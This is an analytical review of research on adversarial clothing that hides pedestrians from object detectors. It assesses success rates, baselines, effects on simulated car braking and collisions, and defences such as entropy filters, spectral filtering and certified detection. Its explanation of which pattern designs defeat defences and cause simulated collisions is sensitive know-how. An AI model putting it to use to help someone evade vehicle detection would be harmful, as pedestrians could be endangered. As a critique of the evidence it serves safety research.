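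Few researchers have measured how well adversarial patterns on real garments transfer between detectors. Zhou and colleagues designed their clothes using YOLOv3 and ran four other detectors on the same physical videos. The attack success rate was 84.1% on YOLOv8, 80.9% on YOLOX, 69.6% on SSD and 62.8% on Deformable DETR. The rate on Deformable DETR had been 91.1% in digital tests, so it fell by 28 points with printed clothes, compared with 8.5 points on YOLOv3. A pattern may only narrowly fool a detector it was not designed for, so that small losses of colour and detail matter more.

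### Why success rates can mislead

The need for a baseline grows with distance, as a digital test in *AdvTiles* shows:

| Pattern | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| 2019 pattern | 1.4% | 13.9% | 28.1% |

Random camouflage did at least as well as the 2019 pattern at every distance, so the twentyfold rise in the pattern's success rate from 3 to 9 metres must come from the detector's difficulty with small figures. AdvTiles' advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres.

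Darkness and fog also make detectors miss more people, even those without a pattern. In simulator tests by Huang and colleagues, the detector missed 5.56% of figures without a pattern on a sunny day, 26.39% in fog and 30.56% on a clear night. This partly explains why their patterns succeeded most often at night and in fog. On the sunny day, five versions of the pattern hid the figure in only 29% to 46% of cases.

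A pattern's measured effect also depends on the baseline. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras. In digital tests, the detector missed 4.65% of figures in ordinary clothing, 38.19% with a random pattern and 86.38% with the optimised one. The garment's full effect is the increase of about 82 percentage points over ordinary clothing. A little over half of that increase was due to the optimisation, because the random pattern alone raised the miss rate by about 34 points.

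For the sequence-level clothing, the missing baseline is a serious gap because of the steep camera angle. In digital tests by Zhou and colleagues, the weakest rival pattern succeeded 7.3% of the time from 40° above and 52.5% from 70°. YOLOv3 probably misses many people from the steeper angle whatever they wear, since a weak pattern is unlikely to become so much more effective from overhead. If so, the 86.2% figure from the physical trial overstates the clothing's effect.

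Early trials mostly filmed people from the front. Recent trials usually film them from all directions. For example, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) used frames from video of people turning in circles.

Tests have improved less in the number of people who wear the patterns. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reported on a review that found little variation in test subjects' weight and height or in how they wore the clothes. Six years later, VFACamou was still tested on a single wearer. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) is a better model. Its researchers filmed five volunteers in 116 videos, sampled 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images, and used controls that included ordinary clothes and clothes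 with a random pattern. But five people cannot represent the range of builds, heights and mobility aids on a street.

Many of the target models are old. YOLO-v2 dates from 2017 and YOLOv3 from 2018, and an operator installing a camera today would probably choose something newer. The AdvSerial pattern designed on YOLO-v2 had almost no effect on YOLO-v12n, but newer detectors can still be fooled. In digital tests by Wang, Long and colleagues, a pattern designed on YOLOv8 succeeded 63.2% of the time on YOLO26, a model from 2026.

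Finally, the reported success rates nearly always come from the pattern's inventors, who also decide how to apply the rival patterns. In the main comparison in *AdvTiles*, the fabric by Hu and colleagues reached 39.1% as a limited patch and 96.9% when it covered the whole garment, as its inventors had intended. AdvTiles reached 97.5%, so it was barely more effective than the full-garment version, although it may look more natural. The research groups also overlap. AdvSerial and AdvTiles share two authors, and the first author of VFACamou also led the work on TriPatch.

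### Replications and use in the street

Niederhut seems to have made the only independent attempt to replicate earlier results, and he reports that it failed. He took screenshots of three patterns from published papers, had them printed on shirts, and filmed them under the conditions he had used for his own design.

Niederhut's own shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames, while a checkerboard shirt never did, so his test could detect a working pattern. But his copies of the other patterns were imperfect. A screenshot can change colours and lose detail, and one print was apparently smaller than the original. The inventors of another pattern had never tried it on real cloth. The copies' failure suggests that these patterns are fragile, but it doesn't prove that the original results were wrong. Niederhut's pattern was also fragile, because the version designed on YOLOv2 never hid its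 wearer from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN.

Several companies sell adversarial clothing, mostly as protection against face recognition, which is a different task from detecting a person. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* describes the clothing as a fashion. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warns people not to rely on it, because nobody has tested it seriously and a software update could make it useless.

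An informal test for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* had a better result. A reviewer walked past a shop-bought security camera, first unprotected and then in each product. The camera did not detect her in any of the garments from two brands, even though the makers presumably did not know which detector it used. However, the test involved one person and one camera, with no count of repeated attempts.

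There appears to be no published account of anyone using patterned clothing to evade a working pedestrian detector outside a test. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a detector that misses someone has no detection to log, and an operator would discover the miss only by watching the footage.

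## Does a missed detection mean that the vehicle fails to stop?

A missed detection does not necessarily mean that the vehicle fails to stop. The trials of printed patterns counted how often a detector missed the wearer, but a car's software does not base its braking on one frame. The car may brake for a person the detector misses in most frames, or hit a person the detector finds in every frame over the last ten metres. In simulations of complete driving systems, patterns caused anything from no failures to a failure in every run. No one appears to have published a test of whether a production car brakes for a pedestrian wearing such a pattern.

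### From a box to the brakes

Tracking software keeps a track for each object, which records its position and speed over time. For every new frame, it uses each object's last position and speed to predict where the object should be, usually with a Kalman filter. It then matches these predictions to the detector's new boxes and corrects the tracks.

The software confirms a new track only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes a track only after a longer run of misses. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended values of 0.2 seconds for confirmation and 2 seconds for deletion, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds, so an existing track can bridge a long gap in detections. (The three-second gap that Huang and colleagues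 recorded with a roadside camera would outlast it.)

If the car has radar or lidar, the software combines their measurements with the camera's. It then predicts where each object will go, and a planner compares those paths with the car's own. If the paths cross, the planner lowers the target speed and a controller applies the brakes. The car can still fail to brake for a correctly detected pedestrian if the software predicts that they will stay on the kerb. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, replace most of these steps with a trained network that turns camera images into driving commands.

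### How long a run of misses lasts

Suppose that a pattern makes the detector miss a person in 75% of frames, independently in each frame, and that the tracker deletes a track after ten misses in a row. The chance that the detector misses the person in all of ten given frames is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, but an approaching car records many more than ten frames. In 100 frames, or four seconds at 25 frames a second, the chance of at least one run of ten misses is about 79%.

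The confirmation rule can make things worse. If the tracker needs four detections in a row to confirm a new track, and each frame has a 25% chance of a detection, the chance that any given four consecutive frames will confirm it is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Over 100 frames, the chance of getting four detections in a row is still only about 25%. A pattern that rarely hides someone throughout any given ten frames could therefore keep the tracker from registering them at all.

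Erasing an established track is harder. Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack would need a success rate of over 98% if the tracker deletes a track only after 60 consecutive misses. Even at 98%, if misses are independent, the detector would miss the pedestrian in every frame of a given 60-frame run only 30% of the time.

Real misses are not independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that detections at neighbouring moments are highly correlated, because a detector tends to repeat its error when it sees the same object in nearly the same surroundings. With the same overall miss rate of 75%, correlation can raise or lower the 5.6% figure:

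- Suppose that the detector misses the wearer in every frame of three approaches out of four, and in no frame of the fourth. The chance of missing all ten frames is then 75%.
- Suppose instead that the camera records 15 frames a second, so that a walking step takes about eight frames. If a swinging arm covers part of the pattern for two frames of each step, and the detector finds the wearer only then, it never misses more than six frames in a row. The chance of missing all ten is zero.

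A tracker that treats misses as independent can also delete objects too early. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a lidar detector misses a car for three time steps after tracking it for some time. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent and each has a 5% probability, its estimated probability that the car still exists falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate falls only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent misses improved vehicle tracking in the KITTI street scenes, but the researchers did not test pedestrians.

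### Patterns that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made the first systematic measurement of the gap between missing a detection and failing to stop. They mainly studied patterns that hide stop signs. They printed full-size signs with patterns from earlier papers, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each distance band. They then drove a simulated car towards a sign in the SVL simulator, randomly dropping detections to match the measured rates.

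The simulated car used a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). Averaged over all distances, the patterns made the detectors miss between 5.2% and 71.2% of stop signs, but the car never ran a stop sign.

Most misses occurred too far away to affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One pattern hid the sign well at long range, but YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to brake.

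The 71.2% miss rate comes from YOLOv2, which never detected even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaging the published figures for the ordinary sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the pattern barely affected the detector. The contrast between 71.2% on the detector and 0% on the road is therefore weaker evidence about tracking and planning than it seems.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where a detection can still affect the outcome, from the farthest point at which the detector can recognize the object to the last point at which the car can stop. The share of trials in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average and reached 100% with YOLOv5 at 35 mph.

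Violations also depended on how hard the car braked. In the same setting, an older pattern caused none when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking rules and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system.

### The same test with pedestrians

The finding that earlier patterns had no effect on the car applies only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues, in its original form and in a version redesigned for the critical distances. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian. Each figure comes from ten runs.

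| Speed | YOLOv2, original | YOLOv2, redesigned | YOLOv3, original | YOLOv3, redesigned | YOLOv5, original | YOLOv5, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The average was about 47% for the original pattern and 82% for the redesigned one. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 32% of frames with the original pattern and 88% with the redesigned one. Between 5 and 10 metres, it detected the wearer in every frame with either pattern, but at 30 mph that was too late for the vehicle to stop.

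These collision rates have no control with an ordinary shirt. In the comparison of redesigned stop-sign patterns, the researchers left out conditions in which the car ran even an ordinary sign, and the results omit YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. At those speeds, the car with YOLOv2 hit the pedestrian every time, whichever pattern they wore. Some of these collisions may therefore have had nothing to do with the shirt, although a pedestrian is larger than a sign and probably visible from farther away.

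The shirt patterns were also added digitally to real video, and printed patterns usually work less well. The simulation dropped detections at random, which made misses independent within each band of distance, so it may have produced shorter or longer runs of misses than a real camera would. The car relied on the camera alone, and the attack was white-box. Wang and colleagues leave commercial systems such as Tesla's for future work.

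### Tests since 2025

Later researchers have tested printed patterns from moving cars, real automated vehicles and complete driving systems, but not all three together. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers attached a printed sheet to a pedestrian's chest and filmed it by phone from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. They ran detectors on the video, with no braking system involved. At that speed, a car can brake to a stop in about 30 centimetres, so it could still stop after a long run of misses if the detector found the person in the last metre or two.

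*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of a real automated vehicle on a closed road. When a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs, even though the pedestrian wore no adversarial pattern. A trial of patterned clothing would therefore need to repeat the same manoeuvre with the pedestrian in ordinary clothes as a control.

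Two studies tested complete driving systems in CARLA, another simulator. *AD²* (2026) reports that attacks on the camera input severely affected end-to-end systems. In *AdROD* (2026), a car approached a stop sign with an adversarial pattern on it, made using Wang and colleagues' method. Without a defence, the rate of missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed and much less on how many times a second its perception software ran. If misses were independent, processing more frames should give the detector more chances to find the sign, so this result suggests that misses cluster.

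### Two pedestrians and a phantom stop sign

In *Dynamic Deception*, patterned shirts on pedestrians changed a simulated car's behaviour, but the aim was to make the car stop when it should have kept going. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the shirts. They removed the stop sign from one junction in the CARLA simulator and sent a car towards the junction ten times in each condition. The car used SimLingo, an end-to-end system that describes the scene in words as it drives.

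The car never stopped fully when only one pedestrian carried the pattern. When two pedestrians each carried half of it and stood still, the car still never stopped. When both walked beside the road at roughly the car's speed, it stopped in five of ten runs.

The second carrier mattered because a shirt print is much smaller than a stop sign. When the researchers enlarged a single pedestrian until the print was as big as a real sign, the car did stop. Walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car slowed earlier, which probably made a full stop more likely.

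The control runs weaken the evidence that the pattern itself has an effect. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower picture stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it in one. If the pattern had no effect, a gap as large as the one between five runs with the pattern and one with ordinary shirts would still arise by chance about one time in seven. The evidence for a difference between one carrier and two is stronger, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

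The system reported the pedestrians less often, although hiding them was not the aim. With two walkers, it reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when they wore ordinary shirts, 1.6 times with the pattern and 0.9 times with the plain flower. The pedestrians stayed off the road, so the experiment does not show whether the car would have hit them.

### What a thermal camera adds

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, so it works in complete darkness, unlike an ordinary camera, which records reflected light. The power a surface radiates is proportional to εT⁴, where T is its absolute temperature and ε is its emissivity, a measure of how readily the material radiates. With equal emissivity, a surface at 30 °C radiates about 31% more than one at 10 °C. A warm person therefore stands out against a cold road,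 but the contrast can almost disappear on a hot day.

Printed colours have little effect on the radiation a thermal camera detects, so a pattern made for an ordinary camera usually fails on a thermal one. Patterns made for thermal cameras usually fail on ordinary ones too. To hide a person from a system that uses both, an attacker has to push both confidence scores below the threshold in the same frame. If a pattern succeeds against each camera in 80% of frames, it succeeds against both in 60% to 80% of frames, depending on how often the misses coincide.

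In 2023, Hu and Shi combined a visible and a thermal pattern in one patch, which they report outperformed earlier designs. According to their review, one earlier design had a weak effect on thermal cameras because the visible layer covered the thermal one, while another was too plain to affect ordinary cameras reliably. The clothing that other researchers tested on five volunteers in 2026 also targets both kinds of camera, so adding a thermal camera does not rule out an attack.

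*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable panel that can change its thermal pattern to suit the background. The paper reports success rates against thermal detectors of 95.59% in digital tests and 76.55% in physical tests with fixed patterns. Switching patterns raised the physical rate to 91.55% at best. The work has a military purpose and tested detectors, not vehicles. Because the panel targets only thermal detectors, an ordinary camera might still detect the wearer.

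### Would radar or lidar make the car brake?

A printed pattern does not change the distances that radar and lidar measure, but black clothing can affect lidar somewhat because black surfaces absorb laser light. Motro and Ghosh give this absorption as one likely reason why the detector in their example lost the car.

How much radar helps a pedestrian depends on what the software does when only the radar or only the camera detects someone in the way. If detection by either sensor triggers braking, a pattern that fools only the camera will not prevent it. If the camera must also detect the person, fooling the camera is enough to prevent braking. Engineers have a reason to require both detections, because doing so reduces braking for harmless objects.

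Even when radar and lidar both register a person, a car may not brake. In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, radar registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The car was then more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Stopping within Uber's braking limits would have taken about 42 metres, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

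The software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It therefore could not determine that she was crossing the road, and predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then withheld braking for one second, under a rule Uber had introduced because of false alarms.

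The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The case shows that tracking and prediction can fail after the sensors have worked. It involved no adversarial pattern, however, and because the system was still in development, it does not show how today's cars behave.

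Lidar did not prevent collisions in a simulation of Apollo either. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), malware altered the camera feed to hide a crossing pedestrian for about a second at a chosen moment, and the car crashed in 119 of 144 runs.

The closest evidence for production cars comes from the IIHS tests. At least one car with radar did not slow for a dummy in reflective strips, even though the dummy is built to resemble a person to radar as well.

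## Can a system recognise and remove an adversarial pattern?

Some defences alter the image before it enters the detector, or limit the numbers that pass between its layers, so an operator can add them without retraining the detector. They can help considerably against a small patch. But in October 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported that a single set of clothes had defeated eight such defences, as well as a detector trained to resist attacks.

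### What the defences look for

Gradient smoothing detects sharp changes in brightness. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) describes software that measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, finds the small blocks of the image where these differences are largest, and darkens the pixels in those blocks, especially those that differ most. In tests on an image classifier, a patch of noise covering about 2% of the picture cut accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Smoothing restored it to 70.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 71.1%.

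The method works if the pattern has sharper contrasts and finer detail than its surroundings, as digital noise does. Patterns designed for printing usually lack these features, because the optimisation that generates them penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Entropy filters search for regions with unusually varied pixel values. The entropy of a small window is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of its pixels at each brightness level. A plain grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common levels has 2 bits, and one with 256 has 8. According to the algorithm in *SpaNN* (2025), a defence called Jedi flags windows whose entropy exceeds a threshold derived from the entropy of clean images. A small network then completes the shape of the flagged region, and the software paints over it. Jedi's developers reported that it detected 90% of patches on average, according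 to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Another defence, IDBD, combines entropy with a check for sharp gradients.

*PAD* (2024) points out that setting an entropy threshold requires knowing beforehand what clean images and patches look like. Harmless foliage can have high entropy, and an adversarial pattern made of a few flat colours can have low entropy. PAD's own filter instead relies on the assumption that a patch's content can't be predicted from its surroundings. This is reasonable for a board held in front of a coat, but doubtful for a fabric with a repeating pattern, where most of what surrounds any piece is more of the same pattern.

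A third approach is to train a separate model to recognise patches. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains one to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. An attacker may disrupt this marking, so a second step masks a whole square if the marked pixels are close enough to a square of an expected size. This guarantees that the mask covers the patch if the patch is such a square and the first step was not too far off. In tests on COCO where the attacker did not know about the defence, a 100 × 100 pixel patch reduced an undefended detector's mAP to 14.4%. The defence raised it to 45.0%, close to the 49.0% on clean images. NAPGuard (2024) also uses a trained patch detector.

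Clothing undermines this approach in two ways. The model may miss a shirt, because it isn't square and may look nothing like the patches in the training images. Even if the model marks the shirt perfectly, masking it removes most of the person. Wu and colleagues found that even a plain grey rectangle on the body makes detection much worse.

Feature clipping works inside the detector by capping the unusually large values that a patch tends to produce in the layers that compute features. FNC caps them everywhere, while APE first locates the suspicious region. Clipping relies on the pattern getting its effect from a few extreme values. Suppose a pattern needs a total effect of 100 units. A cap of 6 reduces the total to 30 if it comes from 5 positions with 20 units each, but changes nothing if it comes from 25 positions with 4 units each.

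A larger pattern can spread its effect in this way. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested FNC on patches of increasing size. At the usual size, Faster R-CNN had an AP of at least 53% with FNC and 37.3% without it. FNC gave no benefit against a patch that was one and a half times as wide and as tall and was designed with FNC in place. On a person whose bounding box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, this enlargement increases the patch's share of the box from about 12% to 26%.

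The last approach adds a border to the image instead of removing anything. Developers optimise the pixels of this border, called a defensive frame (UDF), to raise the scores that a patch lowers. The frame can affect distant parts of the image for the same reason that a patch in the corner can hide people elsewhere. However, developers optimise it against particular patches, so a different kind of pattern may need a different correction.

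### Nine defences against the same clothes

The Tsinghua researchers tested all of these defences except PAD, which they describe as very slow. They also tested adversarial training, in which developers train the detector itself on attacked images. They used Faster R-CNN and FCOS as detectors for rendered images, but only Faster R-CNN in the physical test.

Two actors (aged 22 and 28, 178 and 188 cm tall) wore printed shirts and trousers and turned in circles in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector produced no "person" box with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. Every published rate is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames, 64 of each actor.

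The researchers designed four sets of clothes, one against each of three detectors (undefended, adversarially trained, and with FNC) and one against all three together. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defence | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for adversarially trained detector | Clothes for FNC | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
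| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC (clipping) | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| APE (clipping) | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| Gradient smoothing | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD (entropy and gradients) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi (entropy) | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
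| NAPGuard (patch detector) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Defensive frame | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |

A defence needs an adaptive test, in which the attack is designed to beat that defence. The adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in 7 of 128 frames when the clothes were designed to fool the undefended detector, and in 98 when they were designed to fool the adversarially trained detector itself. The first test alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The second figure is the relevant one if an attacker knows or guesses which defence the operator uses.

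An attacker did not need to know the exact defence. The fourth set of clothes succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against each of the nine defences, although the researchers had designed it with only two of them in place, which made it a transfer attack against the other seven. Gradient smoothing, for example, had seemed fairly strong against the first set, which succeeded 28.12% of the time, but the fourth set succeeded 82.81% of the time.

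All four sets of clothes fooled the detector exactly as often with Segment and Complete or NAPGuard as with no defence. Apparently neither defence recognised the clothes as a patch in a way that changed the result in any frame. Jedi was worse than no defence against two of the sets. It may have flagged the clothes correctly but then painted over so much of the wearer that little was left to detect.

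The defences worked best when the camera saw the wearer from the side. From the front, at 4 metres, the fourth set succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. Averaged over all angles, its success rate fell with distance against most defences, but not against adversarial training or Jedi. The researchers suggest that this happened with adversarial training because the retrained detector is worse at finding small figures. At every distance tested, the attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against each defence.

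The physical test is too small to rank the defences. The two best results against the fourth set, 64.84% and 69.53%, differ by only six frames, and neighbouring frames of a turning actor are very similar. The researchers also give no miss rates for ordinary clothes. This hardly matters for the adversarially trained detector, which found the wearer in 121 of 128 frames in one of the other outfits. But the attacks' success rates against Jedi never fall below 78.91%, and the table doesn't show how much of that is due to the pattern and how much to damage done by the defence itself.

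### Separating fine detail from coarse

In April 2026, three of the same researchers and two others published a new defence in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the observation that adversarial patterns contain stronger contrasts than ordinary image regions at several scales, from fine speckle to broad blotches.

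Their filter measures these contrasts with a wavelet transform. It divides a greyscale version of the image into blocks of two by two pixels, with values a and b in the top row and c and d below. From each block it computes one coarse value, (a + b + c + d)/2, and three differences:

- left against right, (b + d − a − c)/2
- top against bottom, (c + d − a − b)/2
- one diagonal against the other, (a + d − b − c)/2

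In a plain block, all three differences are zero. In a tiny checkerboard with values of 0.2 and 0.8, the diagonal difference is 0.6 in size. The coarse values form an image half as wide and half as tall, and repeating the calculation on that image measures contrast at the next larger scale. The software blurs every region where the differences are too large, using up to three scales. It then runs the detector on each blurred version and on the original, and merges the resulting boxes.

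An attacker who knows about the filter can try to evade it with a low-contrast pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the filter with a detector adversarially trained to resist faint patterns. They tested three kinds of adaptive attack and report the most damaging result for each. On the board pattern by Thys and colleagues, AP was 71.68%, 71.85% and 58.78% with the filter alone, and 90.04%, 88.00% and 92.71% with the combination.

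This table gives AP for Faster R-CNN under attacks designed against each defence. The patterns are the board, the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, the tiled fabric by Hu and colleagues, and a 2023 camouflage suit by some of the same researchers.

| Defence | No attack | Board | T-shirt | Tiled fabric | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21% | 36.99% | 8.93% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| Gradient smoothing | 95.93% | 24.76% | 3.51% | 3.91% | 4.25% |
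| Jedi | 92.67% | 64.40% | 27.36% | 2.30% | 0.70% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.21% | 57.72% | 35.53% | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Spectral filter | 96.34% | 58.78% | 60.16% | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| Adversarial training | 95.96% | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| Spectral filter and adversarial training | 96.12% | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

Several of the older filters help against a pattern on a board even when the attacker accounts for them, but none helps much against clothing. The spectral filter alone does little better against clothing. The combination is far stronger than either part and does not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs of people, but it lowered the summary score on COCO, which covers eighty kinds of object, from 0.374 to 0.349.

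Other detectors gained less. Averaged over the four patterns, the combination reached 56.23% on FCOS and 57.81% on YOLOv8. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored only 66.25% even on photographs without any attack. On that detector, gradient smoothing with adversarial training did better against camouflage than the new filter (60.42% versus 53.07%).

The complete defence takes 56.8 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone. That is about 18 frames a second, too slow for a camera that records 25. A reduced version takes 23.3 milliseconds and would keep up, but its AP against the board is 78.91%, compared with 88.00% for the complete defence.

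The argument for combining the two parts has a gap. Zhang and colleagues say that a pattern with small differences at every scale must also change the pixels only slightly, and adversarial training covers slight changes. But they prove only the converse, that slight changes to the pixels produce small differences. Repainting a black shirt white changes every pixel of the shirt as much as possible, yet the differences inside it stay at zero. Patterns with large areas of even colour might therefore escape both parts. The combination did worst against camouflage, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

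### Does it answer the 2025 result?

A system can recognise and remove adversarial patterns only in part. The new paper does not test the clothes that defeated the nine defences. It states that no unrestricted clothing attack exists and uses two restricted ones, a fabric that has to repeat and a suit that has to look like camouflage. But the 2025 clothing pattern was unrestricted. In rendered images, it left an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with an AP of 5.97%, whereas the two patterns in the new paper left one with 29.08% and 39.59%. Unless the two detectors were trained quite differently, the new defence was tested against weaker attacks than the 2025 pattern.

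Its physical test was also easy. Zhang and colleagues used 12 videos of people wearing the tiled fabric or the camouflage suit, and their combined defence reached an AP of 100% on both. But the clothes were designed to attack the undefended detector, and adversarial training alone reached 99.01% on the fabric and 100% on the camouflage, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the filter adds. Without adversarial training, the spectral filter reached 85.94% on the fabric and only 18.95% on the camouflage, where simple gradient smoothing reached 98.83%.

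To answer the 2025 result, the researchers would have to design an unrestricted outfit against the combined defence, print it and film several people wearing it. Until someone does this, the best guide is the rendered results, which suggest that adaptive clothing would still cause many misses, though far fewer than with the older filters.

### A guarantee instead of a test

An adaptive test shows only that the attempted attacks failed. Certified defences instead offer a proof that covers every possible pattern within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defence that works with any existing detector.

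ObjectSeeker removes the patch without trying to find it. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. Wherever the patch is, some lines will miss it, and blanking the side that contains it removes it completely. If the detector still finds the person in what remains, it will do so whatever the patch looks like. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all the runs in a way that an attacker cannot use to delete a correct one.

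Xiang and colleagues can check each object in a test collection against every possible patch position, because the images without the patch do not depend on what the attacker prints. If an object passes, the defence will always output a box with the right label that overlaps at least part of that object. They call the share of objects that pass "certified recall". In the main tests, the patch was a single square covering 1% of the image.

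| Position of the patch | Certified recall on KITTI |
|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% |
| On the object | 10.3% |

These results are for YOLOR, a one-stage detector, on German street scenes, with cars, pedestrians and cyclists counted together. The detector's threshold was set to find 80% of objects in normal use. The guarantee counts any overlap with an object as a detection, a weaker standard than usual, which is how 82.3% can exceed 80%. That may not be enough for a car, which must also estimate how far away the person is.

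The 10.3% figure covers only the cases with a proof, and an attacker could not necessarily hide the other 89.7%. The proof applies even to an attacker who could set every pixel of the patch exactly, which no printer and camera can do.

Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 93.2% to 92.9% AP. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because with 30 lines in each direction ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times on every image. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second on another dataset, but with 10 lines, smaller images and eight graphics cards.

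The guarantee does not extend to whole garments. In a 1280 × 720 pixel image, 1% of the area is a square 96 pixels wide. On a nearby pedestrian whose box measures 150 × 375 pixels, that square covers about a sixth of the box, roughly the size of a print on the chest. A shirt and trousers cover nearly the whole body, so any blank area that hides the pattern also hides the wearer. Certified recall falls as the patch on an object grows. Two separate patches are even harder to defend against. In a small trial with two patches, each half the size, certified recall was 5.1% for patches on the object.

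The guarantee is more useful against patterns that don't touch the person, such as the corner patches of Saha and colleagues or a sign beside the road. For these, certified recall barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. The guarantee is less useful against a painted crosswalk, which counts as a patch on the object because the road shows inside the pedestrian's box.

Two certified defences do not fill this gap because both protect classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers models that list the objects in a picture without locating them. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify that a system will detect harmful patches.

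### Would a filter react to a mural?

A filter measures contrast or entropy, not whether someone chose a pattern to fool a camera. A busy mural, a floral dress or a striped shirt could easily exceed its threshold. Neither Tsinghua paper includes a test with murals or patterned clothes from a shop.

The closest evidence comes from rendered figures in clothes with a random texture, which the researchers used as a control in 2025. Without a defence, Faster R-CNN had an average precision (AP) of 88.52% on these figures. Gradient smoothing, clipping, both entropy filters and NAPGuard changed AP by no more than about one point. The defensive frame lowered it to 73.25%, and Segment and Complete lowered it to 48.46%. On FCOS, Segment and Complete lowered AP from 63.67% to 29.60%. It probably misclassified the harmless texture as a patch and masked the wearers, although it was ineffective against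 the printed adversarial clothes.

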